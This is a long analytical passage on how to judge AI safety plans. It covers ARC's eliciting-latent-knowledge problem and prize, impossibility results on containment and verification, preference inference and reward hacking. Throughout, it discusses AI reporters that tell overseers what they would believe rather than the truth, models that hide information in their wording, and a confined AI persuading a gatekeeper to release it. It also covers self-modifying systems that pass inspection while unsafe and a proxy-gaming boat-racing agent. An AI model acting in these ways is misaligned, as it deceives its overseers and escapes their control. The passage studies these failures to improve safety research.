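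Shlegeris's other reasons are mostly about which problems to work on. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this is usually false, because a method that is safe under that assumption is also safe under milder ones. A researcher might also work on bad scenarios because effort makes more difference there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, p, rises along a logistic (S-shaped) curve as alignment research progresses. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. So someone who is nearly sure of either success or failure should prepare for a world where the outcome is less certain, which for a pessimist means a world that is better than expected.

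Another reason is that unlikely failures add up. Shlegeris's example is a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He doesn't think this is likely, but he suspects there are about 100 equally plausible stories. If each had a 0.1% chance of coming true, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. A judge who dismissed the 100 objections one at a time as too unlikely would miss this combined risk.

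When a defender calls a critic's story far-fetched, the right answer depends on why the critic assumed the worst. If an adversary is at work, the story may well come true, and the defender has to show that the adversary can't find the weakness. A critic who is only looking for a general solution can agree that the story is unlikely and keep working on it, but hasn't given anyone a reason to think the plan will fail.

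### The engineering reply

The argument for the engineering standard is that nobody can rule out every conceivable failure, and that every precaution takes time or money. Developers should therefore prevent the failures that are likely and damaging enough to justify the precautions, and accept the rest.

A former fraud-prevention consultant made this case in a comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's sequel to the first dialogue. The commenter knew from experience that even big, successful companies can be bad at preventing fraud, but wondered whether this was really a mistake. Such a company's yearly losses to fraud are a tiny part of its costs. Losses 100 times as large would put it out of business, but they are unlikely, so it skips the more elaborate precautions its security experts want.

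A defender of the worst-case standard can accept all this about fraud and still deny that it applies to advanced AI. The company knows roughly what fraud costs because it has years of records, and it can survive a bad year. Nobody has such records for AI more capable than people, and the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from. The commenter also asked whether fraudsters would suddenly become more numerous and powerful. They may not, but the critics worry that AI will suddenly become more powerful.

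Yudkowsky's sequel has a useful test for cases in between. When asked how important the security mindset is for a new kind of system, Coral asks how new it is. For a very simple system connected to the Internet, someone with ordinary paranoia may be able to look up the usual defences and use well-checked software. Developers who have to invent their own best practices have a much harder job. They also have the least evidence for estimating how likely a failure is, and the engineering standard depends on that estimate.

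### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues applied the worst-case standard to what they call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about things people can't see for themselves.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that protects a diamond by operating the many devices in a vault. For each sequence of actions it could take, the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and it carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Most of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But the AI could hardly have predicted that video without working out that the picture would be there, so the fact people need is somewhere in its calculations.

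More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, partly because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

The obvious method is to give the AI an extra part, called the reporter, which uses the AI's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on easy cases, where a weaker AI runs the vault and they can spot any tampering, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

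Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the part of the AI's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. In the easy cases the person is right, so both give the same answers. If the diamond is gone but a picture of it is in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the trainers make a mistake, the human simulator gets the better score, because it copies the mistake.

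### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a better method by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker describes a situation in which this training might fail and the bad reporter it could produce there. The builder can reply that the situation is implausible, for example by asking for details until the story contradicts itself. If the situation still seems plausible, the builder has to propose something new.

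The breaker's situation can be unrealistic. In the standard one, the AI and the people each reason with a Bayes net, the diagram described earlier that links facts by how they affect each other's probability. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real AI would be much messier. But the simple AI could exist, and they see no reason why a method that works on messy systems should fail on it.

The breaker still has to show quite a lot. The reporter's answer must be clearly wrong about something as plain as whether the diamond is in the room, and the AI must understand the question and know that the answer is wrong. Some stories fail, such as one of Christiano's in which an AI predicted the world by simulating it in atomic detail. He noticed that this was impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself. He had to revise the story so that the AI reasons about some things at a higher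 level, but still in terms unfamiliar to people.

One of the builder's proposals was to let a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what happened and can give the reporter the right answers even when the watchers are wrong. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. A watcher thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitated the watcher would now get the answer wrong in training, and the direct translator would get it right.

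The breaker answered with a better imitator, a reporter that reasons like a person who has patiently checked for all 100 weaknesses. It catches number 9, so it does as well in training as the direct translator. Later the AI running the vault finds an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. The direct translator would report the attack, but the imitator would miss it, because no amount of checking would reveal it to someone who lacks that fact.

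The builder then proposed having AI assistants teach people the missing facts. The breaker replied that this might take far more computing power than training the vault's AI. Gradient descent can find a model that predicts well without finding an explanation people can follow. This counts as a failure because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computing power than ordinary training. They worry that someone would otherwise build the unsafe version.

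After several such rounds, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concludes that better training data probably wouldn't be enough, and that training would also have to favour honest reporters based on how they work inside. One way to do this is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But an honest reporter has to translate the AI's picture of the world into human terms, and that translation gets more complicated as the picture grows, while simulating a person doesn't. For a big enough AI, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

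### The prize

In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to play the builder, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample published so far. A method could win without solving the problem, as long as the breaker would have to think of a new counterexample to defeat it. ARC judged the entries itself and awarded the prizes at its discretion.

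ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals and that eight of those people won a total of $70,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals by the end of the contest. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which was reserved for a proposal that was new to ARC and either looked especially promising or required a new idea to break. Most proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered.

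One winner, Sam Marks, suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change smoothly. For example, a thief might put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well, so a penalty for sudden changes should count against it. The breaker answered that the AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" is a tiny change to a sentence but reverses its meaning, so even an honest reporter's answers could change suddenly after a tiny change in the AI's calculations.

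ARC also had to decide what counts as plausible in the contest. Several people proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers were useful to a second AI. The reporter could easily cheat by hiding information in the wording of its answers. ARC thought this would almost always be possible, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that this trick defeated. Proposals that blocked the trick failed only if the reporter could hide information in its choice among possible states of the world. ARC considered that a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded them prizes. The difference was worth at least $4,000 to an entrant, and it depended on how pessimistic ARC thought a story could reasonably be. ARC admitted that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest.

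### Where the problem stands

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. ARC later published a paper on how to formalise the presumption of independence, an open problem that was then central to its approach to ELK. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi wrote about one of the remaining obstacles, which was how to estimate very low probabilities.

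Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have now turned part of the breaker's argument into a theorem. They define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable. If Y is the fact in question and o is everything the AI observes, the answer y is honest when, by the AI's own beliefs,

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) for every other possible answer ŷ.

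One theorem concerns an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and the training method doesn't favor any one of the AIs that do perfectly in training. Training may then produce an AI that tells the evaluator what the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that is capable enough will imitate the evaluator.

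The title is broader than the theorem. Friedl and colleagues show that feedback on an AI's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, however good the feedback is in training. A method that produced an honest AI 999 times in 1,000 would still fall short of a guarantee, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI or favour honest systems in some other way. ARC had already told contestants they would probably need to "open up the black box". Friedl and colleagues offer no solution and hope others will propose some.

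The theorem therefore matters most under the worst-case standard, where the possibility of a dishonest AI is enough to reject a method. An engineer would also want to know how likely training is to produce one.

### Who has to prove what

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the burden of proof is on the people who want to build advanced AI. He argues that nobody has shown that such AI can be safely controlled, so those who rely on safe control must prove it is possible.

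The usual reply is that the lack of a proof that something is possible doesn't prove that it is impossible. In 2021, for example, nobody had a method for ELK that worked in the worst case, or a proof that there wasn't one. The 2026 theorem ruled out guarantees from one family of methods and left the others open. Yampolskiy's point refutes someone who claims to know that control is possible, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. A critic who claims that control is impossible has a burden of proof too.

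Both sides are partly right, because research and deployment need different amounts of proof. Christiano's 50% chance of solving ELK was a good reason to spend a year on the problem, but releasing a system with only a 50% chance of being safe would be reckless. Researchers would hardly ever start if they had to prove a solution existed before looking for one, so they only need to show that the work is worth the effort and isn't itself dangerous. When the research is dangerous, such as training a model that could do harm even before its release, they also need to meet the higher standard of proof for deployment.

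Yampolskiy is right to put the burden of proof on the developer when the question is whether to deploy a system. But the developer shouldn't have to prove that safe control is possible in general. Such a proof wouldn't show that a particular system was safe, and a developer may be able to show that a limited system is safe enough without knowing whether people could control a superintelligence.

### One objection, two verdicts

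Christiano and colleagues rejected the simplest ELK method, training the reporter on easy cases, because it might produce a human simulator. They didn't claim to know which kind of reporter gradient descent would find, and they even found it "prima facie plausible" that the method would produce an honest one.

Now suppose a museum wants to use this method in a real vault. Its engineers stage 1,000 thefts with tampering that people watching the video can't see, and the reporter detects 995 of them. A guard also opens the vault every evening and checks the diamond. By the engineering standard, the museum could reasonably accept the system. The objection hasn't changed, but the museum has evidence that the failure is rare, and the guard limits how long a theft could go unnoticed.

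The museum's verdict is good for deciding whether to use this system in this vault. It holds only while the AI can't invent kinds of tampering that the engineers couldn't have staged, because a reporter that imitates a very careful person would also pass their test. ARC's verdict is useful for deciding what to research next, and it gives developers of more capable AI a reason not to assume that a reporter trained on easy cases will report tampering that no human could detect. It doesn't help the museum, which needs to know how often the reporter fails.

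## Objections from the halting problem and Rice's theorem

The title of Friedl and colleagues' paper on latent knowledge is broader than their theorem, as are the titles of several other papers that critics cite against safety plans. An impossibility theorem rules out every plan that needs all of its conditions, but not a plan that can work without one of them.

File compression is a simple example. No program can shorten every file and still recover each one exactly. There are eight files that are three bits long, but only seven that are shorter (four of two bits, two of one bit and the empty file). At least two of the eight would have to shrink to the same file, and the program couldn't tell them apart afterwards. Yet people compress files every day, and three questions about the theorem explain why they can:

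- Which systems does it cover? It covers all possible files, most of which look like random noise. People mostly compress text and pictures, which are full of patterns.
- What counts as success? Every file has to get shorter. A program that makes a few files slightly longer fails this standard but is still useful.
- How much error does it allow? None. A program for storing photographs can throw away detail that nobody would notice.

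The answers show which cases the theorem covers. Dropping or weakening a condition so that a solution exists is called a relaxation, and it has a drawback, such as a slightly blurred photograph.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected dozens of theorems and conjectures that might limit AI and sorted them into five categories:

- **Deduction.** No finite set of rules can settle every question of a certain kind. The halting problem belongs here, as does Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness.
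- **Indistinguishability.** Different causes produce the same observations, so no amount of data can separate them. For example, nobody can recover two numbers from their sum.
- **Induction.** Many rules fit the same limited experience, just as the easy cases in the diamond vault fitted both an honest reporter and a human simulator.
- **Tradeoffs.** Some goals conflict, so nothing can achieve all of them fully.
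- **Intractability.** There is an answer, but finding it would take more time or memory than anyone has.

In their survey of impossibility theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems were too specific or had implicit assumptions that limited their application. One of their examples is Yampolskiy's own argument that people can't stay safely in control of a superior intelligence. The proof assumes a system that takes every command literally, and it relies on paradoxical commands, such as an order to disobey that same order. They point out that the same proof would show that people can't control each other, or even themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy consider the deductive results the most damaging for AI safety because they rule out perfect guarantees, but they think probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

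### From halting to harm

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that prints "hello" finishes at once. A program that tries one number after another, looking for one with some unusual property, finishes only if such a number exists. Running a program doesn't always reveal whether it will finish, because one that is still going after a year might finish the next day. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will finish, or "halt".

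Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this result to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. They imagine a procedure called Harm(R, D), which takes a program R and its input D and always answers correctly whether running R on D would harm people. A second procedure, Control(R, D), blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. They prove by contradiction that Harm can't exist:

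1. Suppose that Harm works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so running it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, carries out a command called HarmHumans.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
5. Harm's answer about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

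The proof is correct, but it has nothing to do with intelligence. HaltHarm could be a few lines long.

To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues need their Assumption 2, which has three parts. The superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The state of the world, which is the program's input, must include every input such a computer could receive. And the program's language must contain a command like HarmHumans. From this they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

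The first part of the assumption is easy to meet, since most programming languages let people write any program. But being able to run any program is different from being likely to. A calculator written in such a language only does arithmetic, and its maker can predict what it will do. Containing a particular superintelligence is as hard as judging arbitrary programs only if it might run any of them and act on the result.

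Alfonseca and colleagues make a more careful claim than their title suggests. They write that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem, but they allow for approximate solutions with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. They also point out that people use phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't settle that question. Their theorem therefore rules out a perfect test for harm, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk has to be large.

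### Programs that people choose to write

The paper received wide press coverage, and researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) thought many summaries had misrepresented it. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what this program will do, even though no procedure can predict what every program will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

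Engineers work with particular programs, which they can write to be easier to check. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. They have done this for an operating system, for example.

CSER also rejects Assumption 2, because developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This restriction would make AI less useful now than it would have in 2021, since many people use AI agents to write and run new code. But developers can instead limit how long the code runs. No procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever carry out HarmHumans, but developers can easily find out whether a program does so in its first million steps by running it for that long on an isolated computer where the command has no effect. This test depends on the isolation, and OpenAI has concluded that it shouldn't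 rely on sandboxes alone.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't be so restricted. They don't prove this claim about what useful AI requires. CSER grants that a complex AI may have consequences that nobody can predict in practice, and calls this "a great potential source of risk".

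### Does Rice's theorem apply?

Critics often support the same objection with Rice's theorem, a more general result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on which output a program gives for each input. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. "Never outputs a password" is a property of this kind, so no procedure can tell for every program whether it has it.

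Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that many traits people care about depend on more than inputs and outputs. Two programs can give the same answers while one takes a second and the other a year, and Fox doubts that anyone would call the slow one intelligent. He makes a similar argument about morality, using the example of a self-driving bus with 20 children on board and less than a second to avoid going over a cliff. A program that would choose well but takes too long would not save them. If intelligence and morality depend partly on speed, Rice's theorem alone can't show that they are undecidable.

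Fox is right about the theorem, but this doesn't help a safety plan much. A trait that Rice's theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable for another reason, as Fox proves for the trait of having a given number of internal states and halting on every input. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof about harm also relies directly on the halting problem, without using Rice's theorem. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable under their definition, which concerns only what a machine outputs. He prefers a stricter definition, which also forbids the machine from leaking dangerous information while it is computing, and he suspects that containment may be undecidable under that definition too. One reason he gives is that in three of five experiments, Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, talked a human gatekeeper into releasing it.

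### Building from parts that work

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. It concludes that developers should start with a few components that they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, rather than train an arbitrary AI and then try to check it. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way, and each would come with a proof that it is aligned.

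Melo and colleagues also recommend building systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation in each layer, so it always halts if it has a finite number of layers. If its input is L bits long, a developer could in principle check its output for all 2^L possible inputs. In practice there are far too many to check. An email of 2,000 characters takes up about 16,000 bits, which allows for roughly 10^4,816 different emails.

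A more practical method is to check each output as the system produces it. Melo and colleagues describe a judge function, a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If it isn't, a filter replaces it with a harmless one. For the email assistant, the replacement might be "Sorry, I can't help with that." Everything that leaves the system then meets the judge function's standard, whatever the network produces. This method takes extra computing time and results in some unhelpful replies.

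This works for any system that always halts, but Melo and colleagues point out that an agent that feeds its outputs back to itself may never halt, even if each step is short. They suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, with few enough final states, about 32, for human specialists to examine each one. A judge that looks at outputs one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. The email assistant might send the first half of a password on Monday and the second half on Tuesday, in two messages that each look harmless.

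Melo and colleagues don't claim to have solved alignment. A system that always halts can still be misaligned, although it is then possible in principle to determine whether it is. They also say the main practical difficulty with the filter is defining the judge function.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that certifies some programs as safe. It is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program, and complete if it certifies every safe one. The halting problem rules out a verifier that is sound and complete for all programs and always reaches a decision.

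Melo and colleagues describe a program designed to fool any verifier. The program runs a copy of the verifier on its own code, then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. If the verifier certifies the program, the program does harm, so the verifier isn't sound. If the verifier rejects the program, the program behaves well, so the verifier has rejected a safe program and isn't complete. But only certifying a harmful program could hurt anyone, and a verifier that rejects every program it can't prove safe will never do that, though it will reject many safe programs.

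Suppose such a verifier examines 1,000 programs, of which 600 are safe:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 30 | 0 |
| Refused | 570 | 400 |

The verifier recognises only 5% of the safe programs, but all 30 certificates it issues are correct. This doesn't contradict the results of Turing, Rice, or Alfonseca and colleagues. The verifier has the nonzero error rate those results imply, but every error is a refusal to certify a safe program.

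Alfonseca and colleagues would not call this containment, because their definition requires a control strategy to stop a machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. Blocking 570 safe programs therefore counts as failure. That definition may suit someone who wants to use every safe program, but a developer who needs only one has 30 to choose from, and can write the next one in a style that the verifier is good at checking.

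A verifier that refuses every program is sound, so the hard part is making one that also certifies something useful. If the 30 certified programs are calculators and train timetables, the company still has no safe email assistant. To show that verification will fail, a critic therefore has to argue that no useful AI will ever be among the certified programs. The halting problem doesn't imply this, though the lack of a known way to verify a useful AI may be a good reason to doubt a particular plan.

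### Finite computers and machines that rewrite themselves

The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that these replies move the problem without solving it. It answers Melo and colleagues with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements in a standard logical language that are true of every finite structure.

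A program's run can be represented as a grid, with each row showing the memory at one moment. A logical statement can describe a grid that begins with the program's starting state, follows its rules and ends with the program halting. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if the program halts. So a procedure that could decide, for any such statement, whether it holds on all finite computers would also solve the halting problem.

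Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a safety property of one fixed finite system is decidable, because a verifier could search through everything the system might do. He objects that the result wouldn't carry over to every other finite system, and that even one search could take impossibly long. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions, too many for anyone to go through.

A verifier can often prove that a system has a property without checking every state the system could reach. For example, a chess bishop that starts on a white square will never reach a black one, because every move it makes keeps it on the same colour. This proof covers every possible game and would work on a board of any size. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no single method can settle all questions about all finite systems, but many individual questions have short proofs.

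Gumbau Mezquita's other main argument is about an AI that rewrites itself after a verifier has shown it to be safe. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that, if the rewriting process can make some safe systems unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

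This conclusion goes further than the proof. Imagine that the email assistant rewrites itself every night to recognise the nicknames it learned that day, but can't alter the filter that removes passwords from its replies. Each version behaves differently from the last, and the changes may never stop. A single argument still covers every version, because each reply goes through the same filter. The theorem rules out a method that works for all self-modifying systems, but we only need a proof about this assistant.

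Gumbau Mezquita would probably answer that an assistant with a part it can't rewrite isn't fully general. He acknowledges in the preprint that his theorem need not apply if developers restrict the AI to a small, fixed set of changes to itself, though this would limit its ability to improve. His objection therefore depends on whether an AI needs unrestricted self-modification to be useful. His definition of AGI requires it, but a company may be content with an AI that lacks it.

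He also considers having one AI supervise another. If the supervisor is weaker than the system it checks, it will miss some violations. If it is just as capable and can rewrite itself too, someone has to verify the supervisor, and then the supervisor's supervisor. This is a serious objection to a plan that relies on a chain of ever more capable AIs and offers no other evidence about the last one. It doesn't rule out using a simple program that checks proofs. The AI would have to find a proof that its next action is safe, and the checker would only confirm that each step follows. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the AI couldn't take safe actions whose proofs are too long, but this again makes the checker incomplete rather than unsound.

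His most general theorem shows that for every verifier of a kind he calls faithful, there is a changing system that is unsafe at every stage but always passes inspection. But these verifiers look only at a finite number of the system's outputs, never read its code, and certify it whenever all the outputs they have seen are correct. A developer who knew all 10,000 requests in the email test could easily fool such a verifier by building an assistant that refuses those requests and answers any others. This is a good objection to relying on tests alone, and people who recommend formal verification make it themselves.

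Gumbau Mezquita sets aside verifiers that aren't faithful, because they either certify nothing or reject some system whose observed behaviour was correct. The verifier that certified 30 programs rejects some safe systems and reads their code, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For a verifier like that, the preprint shows only that it can't be sound, complete and fast at once. He makes the same point about proofs written in a fixed formal system, which can't prove every true safety claim unless that formal system is inconsistent.

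One practical warning in the preprint doesn't depend on any of this. Checking takes time, so an AI that immediately starts using a new version of itself will act without a valid certificate until the check finishes. Developers can avoid this by making the AI wait, but then it is unavailable during every check, and a company in a hurry might skip the wait.

### What a proof leaves out

Even a perfect proof about a program may not show that the program is safe to use. Alfonseca and colleagues could write HarmHumans into their proof as a command because they only needed harm to be possible. Real programs have commands such as "send this message", and whether sending a message causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do next.

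Suppose engineers prove that the email assistant never sends a message containing a stored password. A stranger asks for a hint, and the assistant replies that the password is the name of the owner's dog followed by the year she was born. The stranger now has the password, even though the proof is still correct. The engineers could change the specification to forbid hints, but then they would have to define mathematically what a stranger could work out from a message, which depends on what the stranger already knows.

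Information can also escape without appearing in any message. Fox describes a machine that writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then gives a harmless answer. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, and a proof about the machine's answers wouldn't cover this. Brcic and Yampolskiy say the general problem is that we don't know the axioms of the physical world. Unlike mathematicians, who choose their axioms, engineers have to find out how the world works, and they may be wrong.

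Supporters of formal verification know that they need to describe the world as well as the program. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AGI. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of approaches, which they called guaranteed safe AI, with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within the model. Andrew Dickson replied the same year that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical world accurate and detailed enough to support strong guarantees about the most serious threats.

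Much of this dispute is about how strong a guarantee people expect. If there is a 2% chance that the model of the world leaves out something important, a flawless proof based on that model supports about 98% confidence that the system is safe. That would be a great improvement for many purposes, but it is far from enough for a safety case that must show the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is at most one in ten million. To meet that target by proof alone, engineers would need to be almost certain of the model, and they can only become more certain through observation and experiment. The proof would still be useful because they could use it to identify which assumptions to test.

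The newer work on computability does not answer this objection. Melo and colleagues' filter guarantees only that each output passes a judge function, so it helps only if that function can detect harm. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that no general theorem can determine in advance whether a particular AI will become unsafe as it changes, because that depends on what the AI does.

Engineers can reduce the problem by proving things that depend less on the world. Proving that no message will help a stranger guess a password would require a model of strangers. If the company takes away the assistant's access to passwords, engineers can instead try to prove that the program can't read the file that contains them. People already know how to prove claims like this about software. The engineers would still have to trust the hardware and make sure the owner hasn't emailed herself a copy of the password.

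## Impossibility theorems about preferences, rewards and shutdown

The halting problem limits what anyone can prove about programs in general. Other impossibility theorems target particular safety plans, such as having an AI learn people's preferences by watching them, training it on a proxy score for those preferences, or giving people an off switch.

### Learning what people want by watching them

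Suppose the email assistant has to learn its owner's wishes by watching how she handles her email. She never answers her accountant until the last possible day. She may prefer not to hear from him, in which case the assistant should hide his messages. Or she may want to answer but keep putting off a boring job, in which case the assistant should draft a reply.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI could work out both what a person wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π, where her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation.

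Here are three pairs that fit the owner's habit:

| Value of answering | Value of putting it off | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | She puts it off, whatever the values are |
| 0 | 1 | She takes the action with the highest value |
| 0 | −1 | She takes the action with the lowest value |

All three predict exactly what she does. If the first is right, nothing the assistant does matters to her. If the second is right, the assistant should hide the accountant's messages. If the third is right, she always picks the worst option, so the assistant should do the opposite of whatever she does. That would be the right way to handle the accountant's messages, but the assistant would also delete every message she takes care to keep.

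Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any policy fits any reward function, given the right planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Watching its owner for longer doesn't help an AI infer her reward function, because the theorem holds even if the AI already knows everything she would ever do. Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either, because whatever the AI does, under some reward function it can't rule out, it causes at least half of the greatest loss that any policy could cause.

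Scientists also have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work for choosing a pair of planner and reward function. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three absurd pairs is the policy with a few lines of code added, so all three are among the simplest pairs that fit.

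We also can't distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposite by favouring simple explanations. If a planner and a set of values together fit the person's behaviour, they still fit it when all the values are reversed and the planner is changed to treat good as bad. The reversed version is only a slightly longer program.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a full account of someone's biases would have to explain details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because the argument about opposites only needs a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

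### Adding assumptions about mistakes

A plan can get past the theorem by giving the AI assumptions about how people err, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For example, the company might have the assistant assume that people who calmly say they regret a habit usually mean it. If the owner often complains that she should have written to her accountant sooner, the assistant can then reject the second pair. It couldn't have learned this assumption from her behaviour alone, because her complaints are behaviour too, and each of the three pairs can be extended to fit them.

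This only partly solves the problem, because somebody now has to choose the assumptions, and if they are wrong, observation won't reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an AI with a mistaken model of what someone wants can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. But people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Developers therefore don't have to invent assumptions from nothing, though nobody has written down a set that is known to be enough.

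How much the theorem matters depends on the plan. If an assistant drafts a letter and gets its owner's wishes wrong, she can throw the letter away. People have no such protection if a superintelligence works out what they want and then pursues it without further correction. The theorem doesn't affect a plan to stop the assistant from sending out passwords, because that plan doesn't need a full account of anyone's wishes.

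Another possible solution is to look at how a person thinks as well as what she does. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. She acts the same way in both cases, though her wishes are opposite. Her reasoning would show which explanation is right, since she relies on the cards in the first case and on Bob's behaviour in the second. But an observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that requires further assumptions.

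### Training on a stand-in for the goal

Most training uses a proxy, a score that roughly tracks what the developers want, instead of inferring a person's whole reward function. In one well-known example of what researchers call reward hacking, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

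J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′),

where J is the total reward a policy earns on average. Their first theorem covers all stochastic policies, which are policies that may choose actions at random. Over this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards values all policies equally.

Suppose the email assistant can respond to a customer in three ways, and the company's proxy counts only full answers:

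| | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2 | 1 |
| "We'll get back to you" | 1 | 0 |
| No reply | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant has to treat every customer the same way, it has three policies to choose from, and the proxy is safe. The proxy gives a short reply and silence the same score, but it never scores a worse policy above a better one.

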